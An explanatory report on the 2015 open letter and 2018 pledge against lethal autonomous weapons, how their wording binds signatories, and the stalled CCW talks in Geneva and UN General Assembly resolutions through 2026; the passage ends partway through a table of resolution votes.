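# What followed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and the 2018 pledge against them

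## What did the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge say, and whom did they bind?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. On 28 July 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. On 18 July 2018, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 people pledged to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons, meaning those aimed at people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and organised the pledge.

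Assessing whether the two documents worked means asking whether governments acted, whether the signatories kept their word, and whether signing made any difference. The answers can differ, since a company may keep a promise that changes nothing, and a government may restrict a weapon for reasons unrelated to a letter. Anyone thinking of signing FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks, might want to know what the earlier signatures achieved. The first step is to establish what the signatories of the 2015 and 2018 documents put their names to.

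### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban, defined autonomous weapons in Issues in Science and Technology (2022) as systems that, once activated, can attack objects and people with no further human involvement. The US Department of Defense's definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, is nearly the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) includes armed quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) that can search for and kill people who fit a description, but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose all their targets.

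The line is harder to place for weapons between the quadcopter and the cruise missile. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for these weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if it can search for a target, identify it, decide to attack and carry out the attack on its own. He thinks the machine's intelligence is irrelevant. He considers the homing torpedo, which Germany introduced in the Second World War, semi-autonomous because it steers toward the sound of a ship's propellers after a sailor has found that ship and decided to fire at it. The Israeli Harpy drone is autonomous by his definition because it flies over an area looking for enemy radars and attacks one when it detects it, even if nobody knew the radar was there.

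Even this test is a matter of degree. Scharre asks his listeners to imagine a missile that hunts for a tank. Someone who launches a missile that can search for one minute within one kilometre has in effect chosen the tank, but someone whose missile can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres has chosen very little. There is no obvious point where the first weapon becomes the second, and the right limit for tanks in a city may be wrong for ships at sea. Governments have not settled the matter either. Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a British organisation concerned with weapons law, said in the same podcast that the UK had defined lethal autonomous weapons as machines able to understand a commander's intent. Hardly any foreseeable weapon would meet that definition.

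### The 2015 letter

In the four-paragraph letter, the signatories first argued that AI had reached the point where autonomous weapons were feasible within years, not decades. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties but also make it easier to go to war. They set that trade-off aside and based their case on the prospect of an arms race.

The 2015 letter argues that if one major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, others will follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Weapons this cheap and numerous will reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to target members of one ethnic group. These dangers remain even if the weapons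 work well, since an accurate weapon is more useful to a warlord than an inaccurate one. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI professor who helped start the letter, described a different near-term worry in the Future of Life Institute podcast, that armies will hand decisions to "stupid AI" that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Better software would address that worry but would do nothing about the arms race.

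Most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and they have supported the treaties against them. The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers did not want to build AI weapons, or to have others tarnish their field by doing so, for fear of a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. They were openly arguing partly from self-interest.

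The letter's one demand was "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The words "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control" both narrow the ban. A commentary in The Conversation pointed out that "offensive" set the letter apart from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted defensive autonomous weapons banned too. The letter's demand did not cover defensive guns already on ships, such as the American Phalanx, which can fire by itself when the ship is under attack.

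The other qualification, "meaningful human control", came from Moyes and his colleagues. Moyes explained that a person who presses a button because a screen prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not meaningfully in control. Commanders need to know enough about where and when a weapon will use force to judge the consequences, and they lose that ability as it operates over a wider area for a longer time. The letter does not define the term. The term itself sets no limit in minutes or kilometres, and no later agreement has set one.

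The letter also doesn't name an addressee. News reports called it a letter to the United Nations, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". Those talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Only governments could enact the ban the signatories wanted, so the letter was in effect a request to them.

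Walsh and his colleagues released the 2015 letter in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, said he had helped "instigate" it. FLI hosted the text and managed the signatures. When a former US Army officer attacked the proposal that autumn as unrealistic and dangerous, Walsh and Russell wrote the reply with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI (Tegmark, 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*).

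The press wrote mostly about famous signatories such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) highlighted signatories closer to the technology, including Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, 21 of his laboratory's engineers and scientists, and more than 14 current and past presidents of professional associations in AI and robotics.

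Figures for the number of signatures vary widely, mainly because the letter stayed open. On launch day, an Associated Press story carried by R&D World (2015) counted 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts, while CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, put the researchers alone at over 1,000. By 14 August, Walsh cited more than 2,700 researchers. On 15 January 2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other endorsers, and by May 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 34,378 signatures in all. Most of the researchers who had signed by January 2016 therefore did so in the first three weeks. Researchers made up only about 15 per cent of the total by that January, so the larger totals measure public support more than expert opinion. According to the signatories page of the Future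 of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), published signatures go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review.

### The founders' letter of 2017

Two years later Walsh returned to the same conference, this time in Melbourne, with a letter from company founders. The Future of Life Institute's press release of 20 August, *Killer robots* (2017), reports that 116 founders from 26 countries signed it. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, counted nearly 100 companies. The signatories included Musk, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

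This letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), was addressed to the states that belong to the CCW. The founders offered technical advice and begged those states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The press release calls for a ban but the letter does not, and Fortune (2017) described the letter as "more circumspect". A founder could therefore sign without endorsing a prohibition, although Russell and Ryan Gariepy, the first to sign, both asked for one in statements that accompanied the release.

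The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They promised nothing about their own companies, though Gariepy's company, the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, had already made a promise of its own. It announced on 13 August 2014 that it would not make weaponised robots "that remove humans from the loop" and would keep working for its military clients. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) called Clearpath the first company believed to have made such a declaration.

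### The 2018 pledge

FLI turned a promise like Clearpath's into a pledge that anyone could sign. Tegmark announced it on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm, and Walsh was again among the organisers. "I'm excited to see AI leaders shifting from talk to action," Tegmark said in the press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). At launch, the signatories included organisations from 36 countries and individuals from 90. By the end of the month, more than 220 organisations and 2,800 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast. The pledge had 5,218 signatures in April 2026.

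The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) states that the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine". The signatories' moral reason was that machines would make such decisions while other people, or nobody, bore the blame. Their practical reasons were that lethal autonomous weapons would remove the risk and difficulty of killing and make it hard to tell who had attacked, and that one group acting alone could start an arms race that no existing institution could manage. They called on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws against the weapons.

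Up to this point the pledge resembles the letters. The next sentence does not. Such laws being absent, the signatories wrote, they would hold themselves to a high standard and would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. Almost every word in that clause does some work:

- "Participate in" covers a signatory's own work on a weapon. "Support" reaches further, perhaps to money, parts, computing power or advice, and has no definition.
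- "Development" comes before any product exists, so a research project can break the pledge even if no factory ever builds the result.
- "Manufacture" and "trade" extend it to factories and dealers, and possibly to investors. Vy Capital, an investment firm, signed.
- "Use" would matter most to armies, and no government or army is on the list of organisations.

The promise in the 2018 pledge limited the signatories' own conduct instead of asking others to act. The 2015 letter bound nobody. It said that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, but it did not commit its signatories to refuse such work, and a person can consistently favour a ban and go on working until it takes effect. A researcher who signed the letter and then built an offensive autonomous weapon would look inconsistent, while one who signed the pledge and then built a lethal one would have broken a promise,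 whatever governments had done in the meantime.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* binds its signatories, who are listed as either organisations or individuals. The organisations include Google DeepMind, which is listed first, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, Clearpath, Element AI and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. Google, which owned DeepMind, is not among them. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, and a number of Google engineers signed as individuals. Musk did too. His entry mentions SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI to identify him, but none of the three is listed as an organisation. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, are bound by both their own signatures and their laboratory's. Russell, Bengio, Walsh and Tegmark also signed.

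People can reasonably disagree about what an individual signature commits an executive to. On its face, it covers the signer's own acts, including running a company. A chief executive who approves a weapons contract has participated in it in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the company promised nothing. An engineer who signed probably has not participated if another department of the company takes such a contract.

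### What the pledge leaves out

The most important exclusion appears in the press release, not the pledge. In the release, Conn defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition leaves out the drones of the time, which people controlled. It also leaves out systems that "merely defend against other weapons", on the ground that "lethal" implies killing a human. The Future of Life Institute (2020) kept to this view in a list of myths and facts, arguing that an AI defence against autonomous weapons, like a missile defence, would need no human control because its target is another weapon.

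The ban demanded in the 2015 letter depended on whether a weapon was offensive or defensive, while the 2018 pledge depends on the weapon's target. A sentry gun that guards a border by shooting intruders is arguably defensive, so the letter's ban might not have covered it, but the pledge does because the gun kills people. The Harpy presents the opposite problem because it is an offensive weapon that looks for radars, although Scharre remarked that anyone standing next to the radar will probably die as well. Neither the pledge nor the press release settles whether such a weapon "targets a person", or whether a missile that hunts for tanks with crews inside does.

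The pledge also doesn't specify how much human involvement a weapon needs to fall outside the phrase "without human intervention". The Verge, in a report carried by MacSurfer (2018), gave the example of a gun turret that picks out people by itself and fires when a human rubber-stamps the choice. Scharre told The Verge that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise and that at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous defences against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," he said, and he found the press release somewhat ambiguous about it.

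The pledge also lacks enforcement. It gives nobody the job of monitoring the signatories, does not require them to report on their work, and sets no penalty for a breach. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won’t automate murder, with one notable exception* observed at the time that FLI had no means of enforcement and that a company in breach "would just look bad". The same article noted that Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together held 66 per cent of the US military drone market, had not signed. Nobody had yet asked most of the signatories to build a weapon, which made the promise easier to give, though it might be harder to keep if a defence ministry did ask.

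Finally, the pledge has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving. The signatories gave the absence of laws as their reason for promising, so one could argue that a treaty would release them, but the text does not provide for that. A company that changes its mind might announce its withdrawal, quietly let its policy lapse, or say nothing and keep its name on the list. An open withdrawal is surely more honest than silence, but it would still be a breach if a promise with no end date is taken to be permanent.

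### Three readings of a breach

The pledge is so short that readers can disagree about whether the same conduct breaches it. Three readings cover most of the disagreement. On the narrow reading, a signatory breaks the pledge only by building a weapon that kills people without human authorisation. The middle reading also counts knowingly supplying components or AI models for such a weapon. The broad reading counts any support for military work that leads to one.

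A company might write software that turns a commander's spoken words into orders for a swarm of drones. It would make no drones or explosives, but it would know which swarm its software would direct.

| Reading | If the swarm picks and kills people by itself | If a person approves every strike |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No breach: the company made a part, not the weapon | No breach |
| Middle | Breach | No breach |
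| Broad | Breach | Breach, if the work brings a swarm without approval closer |

Small changes in the facts can change whether the company is in breach. If it also assembles the swarm that chooses its own targets, it is in breach on every reading. If it sold a general speech program and learned only afterwards how the army had used it, it is not in breach on the middle reading, at least until it renews the contract. The commander's order matters too. "Attack the three launchers on that ridge" is a human choice of targets, while "Clear the valley by morning" leaves the choice to the machines, although a person gave the order and the software is the same in both cases. Without a threshold, two people who both accept the middle reading could still disagree about whether the swarm is an autonomous weapon.

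The signatories did not all interpret the pledge the same way. Lucid, an AI company, announced in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) that it would not allow any AI it created to be used for weaponry. In one respect this is stricter than even the broad reading, because it covers weapons under full human control. Clearpath kept its military customers. Walsh, in the Future of Life Institute podcast, welcomed military AI that clears minefields, handles logistics or helps soldiers tell combatants from civilians, and objected only to removing humans from the decision to kill.

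The middle reading seems to fit the text best. The narrow one makes the words "support" and "trade" almost redundant. The broad one covers too much, because, as Walsh himself pointed out, the algorithms that let a self-driving car recognise and avoid pedestrians are nearly the same as those that would let a drone track and kill them. If every contribution to the path counted, much ordinary research in computer vision would breach the pledge, and it is hard to believe that the university laboratories on the list meant to promise that. Still, the word "knowingly" is not in the pledge, and FLI set up nobody to rule on such cases. Anyone who accuses a signatory of a breach therefore has to say which reading they are using, and a charge that holds only on the broad reading is much weaker than one that holds on the narrow.

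## Why have the talks in Geneva produced no treaty?

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for a year when the 2015 letter appeared. By December 2026 they had agreed on eleven principles, several reports and a list of elements for a possible future agreement. They had no treaty, and in November they failed to agree even to negotiate one. The immediate reason is that the talks require every state's consent, so a few military powers could block what a majority wanted. But states have adopted binding rules on other weapons under the same requirement, so explaining the lack of a treaty also requires looking at why those powers objected.

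### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The main text is a framework, and the rules are in protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A state that joins chooses which protocols to accept. There are five, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

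Since 2017 the talks have been held in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a meeting of government delegations open to all 128 parties to the convention. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, whose author sat in the US delegation from 2022 to 2025, puts the usual attendance at 80 to 100 governments, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and every NATO member. Academics, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, also take part in the discussions, but only governments make the decisions.

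The talks can adopt text only if no state objects, so one determined opponent can remove a clause that a hundred states support. Delegations usually argue over a draft all week, the chair learns late on the last night which sentences nobody will block, and the rest are left out of the report. The rule also covers procedure, so a single state can hold up a meeting's agenda.

The majority could partly get around this by using Article 8(2) of the convention, which requires the parties to hold a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority of them, and at least 18, agree. Just Security judged that such a majority probably existed by the end of August 2026. However, the same article requires the conference to adopt any protocol in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus. The majority could therefore probably force negotiations to begin, but might be unable to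 get a protocol adopted.

A state could decline to join a protocol but still have reason to block it, because the protocol would put some pressure on outsiders as well. Critics would have a standard to hold them to, and widely accepted rules can in time become customary law, which binds even states that never signed. Allies might also end up under different rules, a problem that Just Security foresees for NATO if only some states make new law.

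### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, but these meetings had no power to negotiate. Much of the discussion was about what an autonomous weapon was and whether anyone had one. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties replaced these meetings with the GGE at the convention's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and that the GGE was to build on them. The GGE first met in November 2017.

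In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would commit states publicly without binding them in law. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed negotiating a treaty. The talks instead produced a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019.

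Under the principles, international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. The principles forbid no weapon that existing law allowed, which is probably why every state could accept them. Opponents of a treaty could cite the sentence about existing law as proof that the law already covered these weapons, while supporters treated the same sentence as a starting point.

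Supporters of a treaty tried again at the Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Many states wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States, which had suggested a non-binding code of conduct, refused, as did Russia and India. The conference instructed the GGE to meet again in 2022 and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

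Short mandates made the attrition worse. Just Security explains that the GGE met for two one-week sessions a year. Anything not agreed by the end of the second week lapsed, and the next year's delegates started again without much of the earlier progress. In late 2023 the parties therefore gave the Group three years to work on one continuous draft. The mandate, as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". This gave supporters of a treaty sustained work on a text, while assuring opponents that the text might end up as a declaration.

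### The case against a treaty, and the replies

The objecting states mainly argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Its most relevant rules require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians (distinction), not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality), and to take care to avoid harming civilians (precautions). These rules apply to every weapon, so the states reason that an autonomous weapon is already illegal in any setting where it cannot comply with them, and needs no further restriction where it can. The United States and Russia have both made this argument, and in 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles based on existing law.

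Pro-treaty states reply that the present rules do not settle how much a person must know and decide before a machine attacks. Most want a requirement of meaningful human control. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a house occupied by soldiers presumably would not. These rules would be new, because the ban would forbid a machine that targets soldiers even if an army could in principle use it while respecting distinction and proportionality. So the two sides disagree about more than whether to restate existing law. If a treaty would add nothing, the objectors would have little reason to resist it this hard. Their stronger argument is that a general ban would also prohibit weapons that can be used lawfully.

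Russia argued in 2017 that the lack of working examples was a basic problem for the whole discussion. India has also called a binding instrument premature and warned against rules that widen the technological gap between states. One real difficulty, as Just Security points out, is that a landmine is an object, whereas an autonomous weapon is a set of capabilities that may be spread across sensors, computers and communications links. The United States makes a related objection, that "meaningful human control" means different things to different states and in different settings and so cannot serve as a legal duty.

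Supporters of a treaty think that states can define terms by negotiating, and that waiting is itself harmful. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged governments to agree a treaty because the technology is moving fast and such weapons could soon be widely accessible. The argument that there are no examples of these weapons was reasonable in 2017 but is much weaker now. When the parties met in November 2026, they were concerned about the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

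Some objectors also make a humanitarian argument. The United States told the GGE in 2018 that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and help commanders spare civilians, and Israel has argued along similar lines. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and its designers can make it deactivate itself if it finds no target. States on the other side worry that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a fight, as did the signatories of the 2015 letter. Both claims could be true, since total civilian harm could rise if each strike harms fewer civilians but there are many more strikes. The objectors' argument is a reason to oppose a total ban, but it is a weak objection to rules that would permit the more accurate weapons and forbid the others.

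The last objection is that rivals may refuse to join a treaty or may cheat on it. Just Security describes several major military powers as unwilling to limit technologies that could give them an advantage. A state that gives up such a weapon while its enemy keeps it is worse off than before, and an inspector would struggle to tell a drone that a person steers from one that steers itself, because the difference may be a software update. Supporters of a treaty can answer with the letter's argument that an unregulated race leaves everyone less safe. But that argument supports a treaty that includes the rivals, and it does little to reassure a government that expects them to stay out or cheat. This seems the most serious objection because better drafting can fix a vague definition but not the distrust between Washington and Moscow.

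China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its working paper that April listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off, and humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate ones. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, the ban covers almost nothing that an army is likely to build. China can therefore count as a supporter of prohibition while giving up very little, so lists of states that favour a ban deserve some caution.

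### The September text

The Netherlands chaired the GGE from 2024 and circulated a "rolling text", a draft it revised after each round of comments. Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to do so. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) called this one of the highlights of the meeting. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states ready to do so, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. It also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a legally binding instrument in general terms.

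Support for a legal instrument was weaker among the states that spoke most. Of the 26 countries most active in the formal discussions of March 2026, Automated Decision Research found 13 in favour, eight not in favour and five undeclared. Russia spoke most often. By then, little remained of the convention's other business. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes.

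Human control was the hardest issue in the draft. A requirement of meaningful human control had no chance of consensus, so the chair's text called for "human judgment and control", with a note that this "does not imply constant direct human control". The level required would depend on circumstances such as where the weapon operates and what it can do. Many states considered another candidate, the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", too weak because it does not require human involvement with the weapon system itself. A commander's careful decision to launch might satisfy the American wording, while the majority's wording would also require someone to keep some control over the weapon after launch.

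Before the final session, which opened on 31 August, campaigners and the ICRC were mainly worried about cuts to the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots now calls itself, urged governments only to strengthen the text. The ICRC (2026) asked them to keep the draft's four paragraphs of prohibitions and insisted that the definition "must not be weakened or reduced in scope".

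The GGE adopted its report on 4 September. For the first time, it had agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument and a description of what the instrument would cover. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a complaint by Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the adopted report heavily watered down. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva group that funds and advocates work on such a treaty, so his judgements come from one side of the dispute.

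A few words can matter a great deal in the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The adopted version refers to weapons and components "operating together" that can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".

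Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the first of these changes. The old wording covered only components that were functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or a piece of analytical software might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed information into an attack, and the set of components might change from one attack to the next. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. If he is right, states might have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not usually considered a weapon.

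The words about loss of life, by contrast, appear to exclude non-lethal systems, which delegations had disagreed about covering. It is less clear whether the definition covers a machine that picks out and destroys an empty radar station, killing nobody. The definition depends on what a system can do, which suggests the machine is covered because it could have killed someone, but the wording leaves room for argument. After a decade without a definition, the GGE had one, along with a list of elements. It had still not decided whether the instrument would be a treaty, and left that to the review conference in November.

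### Five days and a night in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In a video message, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

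Two plans had circulated in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By the midpoint, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

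Then the wording began to give way. The table follows Løvold's account of the successive drafts.

| Time | Proposed wording | What supporters of a treaty lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on the aim; the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law |
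| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | A firm promise of new rules, which would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The assurance that the result would be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding rules |
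| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate, and to prohibit or restrict anything |

Losing the word "protocol" was probably the most damaging change. Under the CCW, a protocol is a treaty that binds the states that accept it, whereas an "instrument" could also be a declaration or a code of conduct. The parties can still decide at a later meeting to turn the result into a protocol, but any of them can block that decision. A state that dislikes binding rules can therefore spend two years helping to draft the text and still keep it from becoming binding.

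The mandate's word "elaborate" commits governments to develop a text, whereas "negotiate" would have committed them to bargain over one they meant to conclude. Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, which suggests that the difference mattered to Russia. Russia also reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of certain weapons. Without that phrase, an instrument that contained only advice on good practice would satisfy the mandate.

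The earlier dispute over the word "codify" came directly from the argument that existing law is enough. A protocol that only codified existing law would restate the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as they apply to autonomous weapons. That might be useful to military lawyers, but it would leave out the requirement for human control that most states had sought, unless existing law is read as already containing it.

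Løvold was describing closed meetings, and in his headline he blames both Russia and the United States. Other accounts agree about Russia. Rauf says that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, but also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. When decisions require consensus, a reluctant government doesn't have to object if another already has. Nobody outside the meetings can tell whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had, because Russia's refusal meant it didn't have to decide.

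### Achievement or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the talks, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and spoke of a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

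The campaigners saw the mandate as two more years of talk. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained of "pushing the can down the road". Max Tegmark, whose institute had hosted the 2015 letter, said that states had thought it enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons were enabling atrocities.

Nakamitsu's view has some support. The 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself and sets a date. Delegates also start from an agreed definition, which their predecessors never had. But the 2021 conference had also told the GGE to "elaborate" something by consensus, and the states that refused binding rules then were still refusing them five years later. The parties moved no closer on whether the rules will be binding, which is the question that divides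 the two camps. The campaigners' verdict therefore fits the evidence better, although if a government changed its mind before 2028, more of the drafting would already be done than in 2021.

The states in favour of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did in the Oslo Process, the talks that led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so. He thinks their decision depends on what the next two years in Geneva produce and on whether the majority has the will to act. In a forum without the consensus rule, Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty, but they could still refuse to join it.

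## What have the UN General Assembly's resolutions since 2023 achieved?

In 2023, while the Geneva talks were still under way, governments that wanted a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where decisions need a majority rather than everyone's consent. All 193 UN members have a vote there, compared with the 128 parties to the CCW. However, the Assembly cannot oblige anyone to act. Computer Weekly (2023) noted that only Security Council resolutions are binding, and that most others serve to build consensus. On autonomous weapons, the Assembly has asked for a report, called a meeting and urged governments to act. It could also convene a treaty conference, but it has not done so.

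### Why the sponsors went to New York

Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, has been central to the effort. In April 2026 he explained Austria's reasons to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security body for Asia and the Pacific. Kmentt (2026) argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that only a few countries are developing these weapons but every country will have to live with them, because they will be fairly cheap and spread easily. Many of the countries affected, particularly in Asia, are not in the CCW and have no say in the Geneva talks.

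He also thinks the Geneva talks are too narrow, because they deal mainly with the law of armed conflict. They barely cover whether autonomous weapons could cause escalation between states, how armed groups might obtain them, or what human rights law requires when someone uses them outside a war. Finally, the resolutions let the wider world tell the Geneva group what it expects, though this can only work if the states holding up the talks mind being in a small minority.

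The resolutions do not appear to have changed Russia's position. In 2023 its delegate told the UN General Assembly First Committee that the Geneva group, where Russia has a veto, was the only proper forum. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) described the aim of the 2023 and 2024 resolutions as unacceptable.

### What the resolutions ordered

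A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and some weeks later to the full Assembly. The same 193 states can vote both times, but attendance varies, so a committee total from one year is hard to compare with an Assembly total from another. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly | Main order |
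|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A call to finish the text in Geneva |

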